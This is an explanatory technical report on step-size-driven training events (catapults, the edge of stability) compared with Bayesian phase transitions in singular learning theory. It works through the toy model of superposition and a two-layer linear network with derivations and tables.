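# Catapult dynamics and the edge of stability as stage-like training events without a Bayesian counterpart

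## Background: step size, curvature and the Bayesian posterior

A neural network learns through a long series of corrections to its parameters. The size of each correction depends on the step size, or learning rate, which the engineer chooses. Training with a large step size often shows abrupt events. In a catapult, the loss, a measure of the network's error, shoots up for a few steps and then comes down again in a flatter part of parameter space. In the regime called the edge of stability, the curvature of the loss climbs to a value that depends on the step size and hovers there, while the loss oscillates but still falls over longer periods.

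Catapults and the edge of stability can look like stages of learning on a training curve. Networks do acquire some abilities in bursts, and a plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss is often the first visible sign of one. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a mathematical account of such bursts. In that theory, the posterior, a probability distribution over the network's parameters, can switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grows. The posterior doesn't depend on step size, so it can't have a threshold that does, and catapults and the edge of stability need a different explanation even where their plots look the same as those of a posterior switch.

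### Loss, gradient descent and sharpness

Write $\theta$ for the full list of a network's parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, the average error over the training examples. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training data at every step, so nothing in it is random once the starting point is set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the more usual choice in practice, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

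The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives how fast the slope changes. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. A ravine with steep walls and a nearly level floor has high sharpness because of its walls. Other papers use the word for different quantities, some of them meant to predict how well a network performs on new data. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use it only for the largest Hessian eigenvalue and do not claim that it is linked to performance on new data.

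### The stability threshold

The threshold comes out of a loss with a single parameter, $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$ with $a > 0$. The minimum is at zero, the slope is $ax$ and the curvature is $a$ everywhere. A gradient step gives

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta a x_k = (1 - \eta a)\,x_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_k = (1-\eta a)^k x_0 .$$

The factor $1 - \eta a$ determines how $x$ moves at each step. When $\eta$ is below $1/a$, the factor is between 0 and 1, and $x$ approaches the minimum from one side. When $\eta$ is between $1/a$ and $2/a$, the factor is between $-1$ and 0, so each step overshoots the minimum but still lands closer to it. When $\eta$ is above $2/a$, the factor is below $-1$, and each step lands farther away on the opposite side. For a given step size, $x$ therefore moves away from the minimum when the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is called the stability threshold.

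Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a curvature of 20 and step sizes of 0.09 and 0.11. The calculation below starts from $x = 1$, where the loss is 10.

| Step size $\eta$ | Threshold $2/\eta$ | Factor $1-20\eta$ | Size of $x$ after 10 steps | Loss after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 20 | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 383 |

The loss function is the same in every row. A small change in the optimizer's setting is enough to turn convergence into explosion.

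With more parameters, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-dimensional problem. Cohen and colleagues' example has another direction, with curvature 1. At $\eta = 0.11$ the factor there is 0.89, so the run converges along that axis while it diverges along the other. One direction above the threshold is enough to make the run diverge, which is why the largest eigenvalue matters for stability. Momentum, a common modification in which each step carries over part of the previous one, changes the threshold, but the threshold still depends on the optimizer's settings. For Polyak momentum with parameter $\beta$, the threshold is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ at the common value $\beta = 0.9$.

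The loss of a real network is not quadratic. Around any point, though, a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian approximates it, and sharpness above $2/\eta$ means that gradient descent would diverge on that approximation. It doesn't follow that gradient descent diverges on the network, because growing oscillations soon leave the region in which the approximation is any good. Below the threshold there is a firm guarantee, the descent lemma, which Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state in terms of sharpness. If the sharpness never exceeds $\ell$, then

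$$L(\theta_{k+1}) \le L(\theta_k) - \frac{\eta(2-\eta\ell)}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2 .$$

The subtracted term is positive whenever $\eta < 2/\ell$ and the gradient isn't zero. So if the full-batch loss goes up in some step, the sharpness must have been above $2/\eta$ somewhere along that step. (With mini-batches the inference fails, since an unlucky batch can also raise the loss.)

### Gradient flow and rescaled time

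Let the step size shrink towards zero and the number of steps grow to match. The separate jumps merge into a smooth path, gradient flow, which obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

Under gradient flow, the solution on the one-parameter quadratic is $x(t) = e^{-at}x_0$. The parameter approaches the minimum without crossing it, however large the curvature $a$ is, so there is no curvature threshold for stability. On any smooth loss, the chain rule gives $dL/dt = -\|\nabla L\|^2 \le 0$, so the loss never rises and a spike in full-batch loss has no counterpart under gradient flow.

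Runs with different step sizes can be compared in rescaled time, which is the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. One hundred steps at $\eta = 0.01$ and fifty steps at $\eta = 0.02$ both reach time 1. Two runs that follow the same path coincide when plotted against rescaled time. If they were plotted against the number of steps, the run with larger steps would look faster only because each step moves it further. Cohen and colleagues found that, for many but not all networks, full-batch gradient descent stays close to the gradient flow path until the sharpness on that path reaches $2/\eta$, and leaves it soon afterwards.

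Some abrupt events still occur in the limit of small steps. One example is escape from a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. Suppose the curvature in that direction is $-1$ and training starts one millionth of a unit away from the saddle. Under gradient flow, the distance grows as $e^t$ and reaches 1 at time $\ln(10^6) \approx 13.8$. The loss hardly changes for most of that time, then drops. Gradient descent needs about 1,390 steps at $\eta = 0.01$ and about 700 at $\eta = 0.02$, a rescaled time of roughly 13.9 in each case. Halving the step size therefore roughly doubles the number of steps on the plateau but barely changes its duration in rescaled time.

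A step-size event, by contrast, is a change in loss or sharpness that vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero. The oscillation in the last row of the table is the simplest example. At $\eta = 0.01$ the factor is $+0.8$, so $x$ never changes sign and there is no oscillation on any choice of time axis.

### The posterior and the local learning coefficient

Bayesian inference has no path through parameter space at all. It starts from a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, a probability density over parameters before any data arrive. After $n$ examples, Bayes's rule turns the prior into the posterior,

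$$p(\theta \mid D_n) \;\propto\; e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta),$$

where $D_n$ is the data set and $L_n$ is the average negative log-likelihood on it. Familiar losses such as mean squared error and cross-entropy are of this form. The factor $n$ in the exponent means that more data concentrates the posterior on parameters with lower loss.

How much posterior mass sits in a given region $W$ of parameter space? The integral of the expression above over $W$ gives the answer up to a common constant, and minus its logarithm is the local free energy:

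$$F_n(W) = -\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Low free energy means high mass. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 3, it holds about twenty times as much of the posterior. For large $n$, Watanabe's theory gives an approximation with two leading terms,

$$F_n(W) \approx n L_n(\theta^*) + \lambda \log n ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best parameter in the region and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient (LLC). What remains is a $\log\log n$ term and a roughly constant one, to which the prior contributes.

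The LLC measures how degenerate the loss is near $\theta^*$, that is, how much room there is to move without raising it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks like a power of it,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

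and $\lambda$ is the exponent. (In some cases a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ multiplies the right-hand side.) For the bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ the low-loss set is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is zero along both axes, $\lambda = 1/4$. Tighten the tolerance a hundredfold and the first volume shrinks by a factor of 100, the second by a factor of only about 3.2. A lower LLC means that more of the neighbourhood survives a stricter standard.

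The factor $e^{-nL_n}$ heavily suppresses any parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The remaining parameters fill a volume of order $(1/n)^\lambda$. The free energy includes minus the logarithm of this volume, which is $\lambda\log n$.

The LLC and sharpness are different quantities. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the loss $aw_1^2 + bw_2^2 + cw_3^2$, which has an LLC of 3/2 for all positive $a$, $b$ and $c$. More generally, an ordinary quadratic minimum in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda = d/2$ whatever its curvatures, so a minimum with sharpness 20 can have the same LLC as one with sharpness 20,000. Curvature does affect the posterior, because it changes the constant in front of $\varepsilon^\lambda$ and therefore the constant term of the free energy. But a sudden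 fall in sharpness is not, by itself, evidence that the LLC has fallen.

### How two regions swap rank

Consider a region $\alpha$ with higher loss and a low LLC, and a region $\beta$ with lower loss and a higher LLC. With little data, the advantage in $\lambda\log n$ can leave $\alpha$ with more posterior mass. As $n$ grows, the term $nL$ outruns the logarithm and $\beta$ overtakes. The switch is a Bayesian phase transition, and it happens near a critical sample size. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, locate it by setting the difference in free energy to zero:

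$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta c = 0 .$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value for $\beta$ minus the value for $\alpha$, and $c$ collects the lower-order terms as if they were constant.

Some made-up numbers show how sharp the switch is. If $\beta$ has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 1, with no difference in the constants, the equation becomes $n/\log n = 100$ and the crossing is at about $n = 647$. The difference in free energy is $-3 + 5.7 = 2.7$ at 300 examples, where $\alpha$ holds about fifteen times the mass of $\beta$, and $-10 + 6.9 = -3.1$ at 1,000 examples, where $\beta$ holds about twenty-two times the mass of $\alpha$.

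The equation doesn't always have a solution. If $\beta$ has the lower loss, the lower LLC and the lower constant, all the terms have the same sign and $\beta$ leads at every sample size. If the two regions have equal loss and equal LLC and differ only in curvature, the gap between them is constant to this order, so adding data never reverses it. The approximation holds for large $n$, so at small sample sizes the neglected terms can determine whether a crossing exists.

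The formulas in this account contain the data, the loss function, the prior and the geometry of the loss near its minima. $\eta$ appears in none of them. Nor does the number of training steps. Two engineers who train the same network on the same data with step sizes a hundredfold apart face the same posterior, the same LLC at every minimum and the same critical sample sizes. (The usual software for estimating an LLC has a step size of its own, but that belongs to the estimator and not to the definition.)

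The step size still affects what a network learns. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset at several learning rates. Higher rates led to solutions with lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached near-zero training loss. Each solution's LLC is a property of the loss around it, but which solution a run reaches depends on $\eta$.

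The oscillation of full-batch gradient descent when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$ is deterministic, unlike the mini-batch noise through which $\eta$ could enter a Bayesian account of training. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) treat SGD near a minimum as a sampler whose spread grows with the ratio of $\eta$ to batch size, which others call a temperature.

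Reading the sample size $n$ as training time is a subtler mistake. A network usually trains for many steps on a fixed data set, so $n$ stays constant while the parameters change. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) separate the two when studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes only much later. They use the LLC to study which solution has the statistical advantage, and leave the timing of the move between solutions to optimization dynamics. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) connects the learning coefficient to timing in one idealized case, noise-driven escape over a barrier, where the coefficient affects the escape time even when the barrier height is fixed. For ordinary SGD, the connection is still a conjecture. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and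 the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and "conjecturally related" to stages in SGD training.

### Three meanings of "phase"

The literature on these subjects uses one word for three different things.

In the work on large step sizes, a phase is a range of learning rates. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) divides learning rates into lazy, catapult and divergent phases, with boundaries that depend on the curvature at the start of training. A run at constant $\eta$ stays in one phase throughout, whatever happens during training, and crossing a boundary requires a new run with a different $\eta$.

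Chen and colleagues define a phase as a region of parameter space, typically the area around one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero). A transition occurs when a change in sample size changes which region holds more of the posterior.

In everyday talk about training, a phase is a period of time. Mandt and colleagues use the word this way when they describe a "search phase" in which SGD is still approaching an optimum. Hoogland and colleagues divide a training run into periods that they call "developmental stages" instead. A period should count as a developmental stage only if the network's internal structure or behaviour undergoes a lasting change at its boundary, and a kink in a curve is not enough to show that.

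A report that a network "went through a phase transition at step 2,000" could mean that the loss dropped, that training moved from one critical point to another, or that the posterior has a matching switch at some sample size. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. It is safer to use "range of step sizes", "region of parameter space" or "developmental stage", and to reserve "phase transition" for the Bayesian case, where it has an exact definition.

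### Three questions to put to an event

Given a spike, a drop or a plateau on a training curve, three questions separate the possible explanations.

1. **Does the event survive as $\eta$ goes to zero?** The test is to repeat the run with smaller steps and plot the results against rescaled time. A saddle-point plateau stays where it was. A step-size event arrives later, shrinks or disappears.
2. **Does training move from one critical point to another?** Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition: the parameters are near one critical point at some time and near another later, with no third one in between. Bouncing from wall to wall of a single ravine doesn't count, however violent it looks in the loss.
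3. **Is there a critical sample size at which the posterior makes the same move?** One can solve the crossing equation for the two regions, or draw samples from the posterior at many values of $n$ and count how many fall in each. Where such a switch exists it is the Bayesian antecedent of the dynamical transition, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that the dynamical transitions in neural network training have one.

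A training transition can persist at small step sizes without a matching transition in the posterior. Suppose training starts near a saddle in region $\alpha$, stays there for a while and then falls into region $\beta$, where the loss is lower by 0.01, the LLC is lower by 1 and the constant terms in the free energy are the same. The plateau and the drop appear under gradient flow, at the same rescaled time for every small $\eta$, and training passes from one critical point to another. But the free energy of $\beta$ minus that of $\alpha$ is $-0.01n - \log n$, which is negative for every sample size $n$ above 1. The posterior therefore has more mass in $\beta$ at all of these sample sizes, and there is no critical sample size at which it switches. The plateau in training is caused by the starting point and by how slowly gradients grow near a saddle.

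A Bayesian transition can also occur without a counterpart in training. The posterior may switch between two regions that are far apart or separated by a high barrier, and gradient descent may never move from one to the other. Chen and colleagues therefore write that there is no necessary relation between Bayesian transitions and transitions in training. Training with a smaller step size can show that large steps caused an event, but if the event persists, evidence for a Bayesian transition must still come from the losses, the learning coefficients and the posterior itself.

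## A small autoencoder whose loss drops match posterior transitions

Chen and colleagues studied a network small enough to show both kinds of transition. Its posterior switches between solutions as the amount of data grows, and its training loss falls in steps as the network moves between solutions of the same family. This makes it a good standard of comparison for catapults and the edge of stability, although the two sets of transitions match less closely than they first appear to.

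### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input here is a list of six numbers, called features, and the narrow layer has room for two. The output is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights with two rows and six columns, $b$ is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In every example a single feature, picked at random, takes a value between 0 and 1 while the other five are zero. Storing more features than there are dimensions is known as superposition, hence the usual name, the toy model of superposition. The loss is the squared error summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples. With one active feature at a time it has an exact formula, which is rare for a network with a nonlinearity.

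Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When two arrows form an acute angle, each feature leaks into the other's output, and a negative bias can block small leaks. In the best solution known, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon, each arrow has length 1.32, and each output has a bias of −0.618. An input of 1 on one feature produces 1.13 on its own output and 0.25 on each neighbour's. The bias removes the leak when the input is below 0.71, but it also removes the feature's own signal when the input is below 0.35.

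Chen and colleagues show that regular polygons like this one are critical points of the loss. In a 5-gon, five of the six features have arrows and the sixth is unrepresented. A plus sign marks an unrepresented feature whose bias is 1/12, the feature's average value and therefore the best constant guess. A minus sign, which occurs only on 4-gons, marks a corner whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. With six features, the catalogue has 18 families.

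| Critical point | Features with working arrows | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4^+$-gon | 4 | 0.10417 | about 5.8 (estimate) |
| 5-gon | 5 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| $5^+$-gon | 5 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The exact LLCs are half the number of independent directions in which moving the parameters raises the loss. The network has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged and every other direction raises it, so the LLC is 17/2. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also change slightly without affecting the loss, as long as the bias stays negative enough to keep that output silent. This removes three more directions from the count, so the LLC is 14/2. If the spare bias is positive, those three directions do raise the loss, because the bias must be exactly 1/12 and the arrow must be zero. This count doesn't work at the 4-gons,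 because the loss has different second derivatives on different sides of them, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate the LLC by sampling.

### The posterior switch from five corners to six

The 6-gon has lower loss and a higher LLC than the 5-gon, the combination that allows a crossing. The differences are $-0.02055$ in loss and $1.5$ in LLC. For the constant terms, Chen and colleagues use only the height of the prior at each polygon. Their prior is a standard normal distribution, which penalizes long arrows and large biases, and it costs the 6-gon 2.7535 more than the 5-gon. The equation for the critical sample size is then

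$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5\log n + 2.7535 = 0,$$

and its solution is $n = 601$.

They then sampled the posterior directly. At each sample size they generated ten data sets, ran six Markov chains on each, and sorted the sampled parameters by the number of corners and positive biases. The majority shifted from 5-gons to 6-gons between 600 and 700 examples. A network with four features served as a control. The 4-gon reaches zero loss in that network, so the theory predicts that it will be the most common configuration at every sample size, and the samples matched this prediction.

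The agreement between 601 and the sampled range is partly luck, though. The paper defines the likelihood as $\exp(-\tfrac12\|x-f\|^2)$, with a factor of one half, but the losses in its table leave the half out. The free energy formula needs the negative log-likelihood, so the loss difference should be about $-0.01028$. The LLCs don't change, since multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't affect the exponent. The crossing does:

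| Loss difference | Constant term | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02055 | 0 | 445 |
| −0.02055 | 2.75 | 601 |
| −0.01028 | 0 | 1,010 |
| −0.01028 | 2.75 | 1,317 |

With the half restored, the published constant puts the crossing at about twice the sampled value. But that constant also ignores how steeply the loss rises around each polygon and how freely the 5-gon's spare arrow and bias can vary. A rough Gaussian approximation from the loss formula puts these missing terms at around −8, in favour of the 6-gon. At 600 examples, restoring the half shifts the balance by about 6 the other way, so the two omissions largely cancel, and correcting both brings the prediction back down to a few hundred. The Gaussian approximation is too crude at such sample sizes to support a more precise estimate. The sampling doesn't depend on any of these approximations, so it is much stronger evidence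 that the switch is real.

Below about 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the counts. At 4,000 examples, the chains got stuck near their starting points, so the proportions reflected where each chain began.

### Plateaus and drops in training

A dynamical transition goes from one critical point to the next, so a drop in loss alone doesn't show that a transition has happened. Chen and colleagues take a visible plateau as a sign that training is near a critical point, and in this network the arrows show which critical point it is.

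The first set of runs used 1,000 training examples, batches of 20, a learning rate of 0.005 and 4,500 epochs (passes through the data), or 225,000 steps and 1,125 units of rescaled time. Each run started at a 4-gon with a little random noise added, to make training pass critical points with high loss. In the paper's leading example, the loss settles on three plateaus in turn. The first is a 4-gon with one dead corner and two positive spare biases (loss 0.153), the second a $4^+$-gon (0.104) and the third a 5-gon (0.069), with losses calculated from the loss formula. The number of features with working arrows goes from three to four to five, so each drop coincides with the network learning to represent one more feature, and the plateaus are developmental stages by any reasonable standard.

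Chen and colleagues also estimated the LLC every 30 epochs and found that it jumped up at each transition as the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". A second set of 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples, plateaued at the same catalogued loss levels, and the lower levels again had higher estimated LLCs.

The heights of the LLC steps are less reliable than their order. The estimator runs a noisy random walk near the current parameters and measures how much the loss rises. Near the most degenerate 4-gons, the walk sometimes moved to a region of lower loss and the estimate came out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A smaller step size reduces the problem. Even with settings tuned to each polygon, the estimate for the $5^+$-gon was 9.9, compared with an exact value of 8.5.

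Transitions were also uncommon, occurring in only seven of 30 random seeds, all of which the appendix shows. Both sets of runs began in places that favour the staircase pattern, one at high-loss 4-gons and the other in a posterior that, with little data, was spread over simple solutions. The runs show what happens as the loss falls from such places, but give little evidence of how often an ordinary random start would lead there.

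### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

These results are the basis for what Chen and colleagues call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, the conjecture that dynamical transitions in training have Bayesian antecedents. The hypothesis requires only that the posterior's ranking of the two regions flip at some sample size, in the same direction as the transition in training. Neither region has to hold most of the posterior at that point.

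A well-measured transition in which loss and LLC both fell would count against the hypothesis, unless the constant terms are large. If a run has several transitions, and they occur in the same order in training as in the posterior, the hypothesis also predicts that each drop will reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. The catalogued transitions fit this prediction, though the margin is small for the step from the $4^+$-gon to the 5-gon.

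The runs showed eight distinct transitions, each with a rise in the estimated LLC. Chen and colleagues plotted free energy curves for the phases before and after each transition, and in six cases found a crossing that supports a Bayesian antecedent. The other two transitions start from 4-gons with three dead corners. Their curves cross at very small sample sizes, where a slight change in the LLC or the constant term can create or remove a crossing, and Chen and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive.

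The best-confirmed posterior transition was not among the transitions observed in training. Sampling confirmed the switch from 5-gon to 6-gon, but training never made that move. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may happen with low probability per step. This fits the geometry, since the 5-gon is a local minimum with a flat floor, and no downhill path leads out of its immediate neighbourhood. Training did move from the $4^+$-gon to the 5-gon, but the evidence for a matching posterior switch is a calculated crossing at about 380 examples. Samples in that range are hard to classify, and the missing half and the incomplete constants also affect the calculation.

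The hypothesis puts little constraint on the timing of transitions, as the move from the 5-gon to the $5^+$-gon in some runs shows. With the published losses and constants, the $5^+$-gon overtakes the 5-gon in posterior mass at roughly 1,600 examples, but the training set had only 1,000. At that size, the same formula gives the 5-gon about thirty times the posterior mass of the $5^+$-gon. A better constant could change that ratio considerably, but the transition would be consistent with the hypothesis either way. The hypothesis requires only that the two cross at some sample size, not that the posterior for the actual training set favour the region that training moves into.

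A sceptic can also explain the staircases without the posterior. In this catalogue, solutions with lower loss mostly have higher LLCs, so almost any method that lowers the loss by moving from one polygon to another will also raise the LLC. The two kinds of transition certainly share the critical points, as Chen and colleagues point out.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) looks for a closer link by modelling the long-run behaviour of SGD as diffusion through a porous geometry that the learning coefficient describes. This would give the posterior's geometry a direct influence on training. The paper leaves adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step for each parameter separately, to later research. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* studied an agent that learns to reach a goal in a small grid. The agent first drifted up and left at random, then headed for the top-left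 region where the goal often lay, and finally went straight to the goal. At each change, its shortfall in reward fell sharply while the estimated LLC rose. The pattern therefore isn't limited to polygons, but it is still a correlation between loss and LLC along a training path.

### Could the step size have caused the plateaus?

At a learning rate of 0.005 the stability threshold is $2/0.005 = 400$. Chen and colleagues don't report the sharpness of their polygons, so the figures here were calculated for this report from their loss formula.

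Take the 6-gon and keep it regular, so that all six arrows share one length $l$ and all six biases share one value $b$. Near the critical point the loss reduces to

$$L(l,b) = \tfrac13\left[(1-l^2)^2 - 3(1-l^2)b + 3b^2 + \frac{b^3}{l^4} + \frac{b^3}{l^2} + \frac{4\left(\tfrac12 l^2+b\right)^3}{l^2}\right].$$

Differentiating twice at $l = 1.3205$ and $b = -0.6181$, and dividing by six because a shared change moves six parameters at once, gives the Hessian for these two directions:

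$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.931 & 0.540 \\ 0.540 & 0.341 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.25 and 0.02. The steep direction lengthens every arrow and raises every bias at once. Changes that break the symmetry, such as lengthening one arrow while shortening the next, have lower curvature, so 1.25 is the sharpness of the 6-gon. The same method works for the 5-gon. At the $5^+$-gon, the steepest direction changes only the positive spare bias, and its curvature is exactly 2.

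| Critical point | Sharpness | Threshold divided by sharpness | Step size that would reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 1.06 | about 380 | 1.9 |
| $5^+$-gon | 2 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 6-gon | 1.25 | 320 | 1.6 |

None of these curvatures is close to the threshold. At the 6-gon, each step of 0.005 would multiply a displacement in the direction of greatest curvature by 0.994, so the parameters would approach it slowly without overshooting. If the training code averaged the error over the six outputs instead of summing it, the curvatures would be one-sixth as large.

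The 4-gons have no single Hessian, and a mini-batch can be more sharply curved than the full loss. Bounding the curvature of single examples handles both problems. Curvature is highest for an example whose active feature has the value 1, and adding up the contributions of all the outputs bounds it at about 36 near any of these polygons. A batch's curvature is the average over its examples, so even a batch of twenty copies of the worst example would stay below a tenth of the threshold of 400. The curvature could reach 400 only in a very different part of parameter space. For example, a lone arrow with zero bias would need a length of about 24, where the loss is around 20,000.

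Step-size instability therefore can't explain these plateaus or the drops between them. The formula for the plateaus' loss levels doesn't involve $\eta$, and the drops take the network from one arrangement of arrows to another. The usual explanation is slow escape from a critical point, which also occurs under gradient flow.

Chen and colleagues report only one learning rate for these runs, so the runs don't test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, a rerun at 0.0025 should take about twice as many steps to leave each plateau and show the same loss levels in the same order. The match in rescaled time may not be exact, because mini-batch noise also depends on the step size and can move training off a plateau sooner or later than gradient flow would.

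## The catapult in a two-layer linear network

The autoencoder's curvature was hundreds of times smaller than the stability threshold. Lewkowycz and colleagues studied a network whose curvature can start above this threshold. Two short equations fully describe its training, and from them we can derive the catapult and the range of step sizes that produce it. The network's posterior is also easy to write down, so we can determine exactly whether the catapult has a Bayesian counterpart.

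### One data point and two equations

The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. For a one-dimensional input $x$, its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,(u\cdot v)\,x,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the weights of the two layers and each contains $N$ numbers. $N$ is the width of the network. The training set is a single example with input 1 and label 0. If $f$ stands for the output on that example, the loss is $L = f^2/2$, and any perpendicular pair $u$, $v$ fits the data perfectly.

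The task is trivial, and the network can only compute a straight line through the origin. But its output multiplies one layer's weights by the other's, so the loss isn't quadratic in the weights. The catapult depends on this feature, which real networks share.

Two letters need care. Lewkowycz and colleagues write $n$ for the width, but here $n$ is still the number of training examples. And $\lambda$, which stood for the local learning coefficient in the free energy formula, now stands for a curvature:

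$$\lambda = \frac{|u|^2 + |v|^2}{N}.$$

$\lambda$ is the squared length of the gradient of $f$ and the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. With one example, the matrix is a single number. $\lambda$ equals the sharpness where the loss is zero, and elsewhere the two differ by at most $|f|/\sqrt N$.

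A gradient step subtracts $\eta f/\sqrt N$ times $v$ from $u$, and the same multiple of $u$ from $v$. Multiplying out the new dot product and the new squared lengths shows that step $t$ multiplies the output by a number $m_t$ and lowers the curvature by an amount $\delta_t$ (or raises it, if $\delta_t$ is negative), where

$$m_t = 1 + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^2}{N} - \eta\lambda_t, \qquad \delta_t = (4 - \eta\lambda_t)\,\frac{\eta f_t^2}{N}.$$

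As Lewkowycz and colleagues stress, these updates are exact. They contain no individual weights, so two numbers are enough to follow a training run, however many weights the network has.

### Three ranges of step size

In a very wide network that starts with an output of about 1 and a curvature of $\lambda_0$, the terms divided by $N$ are negligible at first. The curvature therefore barely changes, and each step multiplies the output by about $1-\eta\lambda_0$, as on a one-parameter quadratic.

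If $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_0$, that multiplier lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the output shrinks to zero before the curvature has time to change.

If $\eta$ is between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, the output at first flips sign and grows at every step. On a quadratic it would grow forever, but here $4 - \eta\lambda$ is positive, so the curvature $\lambda$ falls at every step, very slowly at first and then quickly once $f^2$ is comparable to $N$. Once $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, the output starts to shrink and keeps shrinking. The extra term $\eta^2f^2/N$ can also shrink the output, but only while the output is large, so the loss can't converge to zero until the curvature is below the threshold. The output can't diverge either, because that would make $\lambda$ negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

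If $\eta$ is above $4/\lambda_0$, the curvature grows along with the output, each speeds up the growth of the other, and training diverges.

In the middle range, the output has to grow from about 1 to about $\sqrt N$ before the curvature responds, and it grows by a factor of $\eta\lambda_0 - 1$ per step. The climb therefore takes roughly

$$\frac{\log\sqrt N}{\log(\eta\lambda_0-1)}$$

steps, which increases only with the logarithm of the width. With $\lambda_0 = 1$, $\eta = 3$ and an initial output of 1, the loss peaks at step 2 for a width of 100, at step 6 for a width of 10,000 and at step 9 for a width of a million. The peak losses are about 4.6, 400 and 46,000. Lewkowycz and colleagues expect the catapult to fall within the first hundred steps or so in practical networks.

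The climb is much slower when $\eta$ is close to the threshold. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, derive the same model and note that training time grows like $1/|2/\lambda_0 - \eta|$ on either side of the threshold. For $\lambda_0 = 1$ and a very wide network, the output takes about 230 steps to shrink tenfold at $\eta = 1.99$ and about as many to grow tenfold at $\eta = 2.01$. Step size alone can therefore produce a long period of slow change before an abrupt one.

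### A run with width 100

In a network of width 100 with an initial output of 1 and a step size of 3, the starting curvature $\lambda_0 = 1$ is well above the stability threshold of $2/3$.

| Step | Output $f$ | Curvature $\lambda$ | Sharpness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.91 | 0.970 | 1.07 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 0.851 | 1.10 | 4.56 |
| 3 | −2.21 | 0.454 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
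| 4 | −0.167 | 0.069 | 0.08 | 0.014 |

The loss rises ninefold in two steps, then falls almost to zero in the next two. Most of the fall in curvature happens between steps 2 and 4, when the output is large. The loss begins to drop slightly before $\lambda$ falls below the stability threshold $2/\eta$. At that point $\lambda$ is still 0.851, but the term $\eta^2f^2/N$ has reached 0.82 and changes the multiplier from −1.55 to −0.73. From step 4 onwards, the output stops oscillating in sign and shrinks by about a fifth per step, while $\lambda$ settles just under 0.06.

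With the same data and starting weights but a step size of 1, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.00005 in a single step and $\lambda$ ends at 0.97. This step size suits the example unusually well because it makes $1-\eta\lambda_0$ zero.

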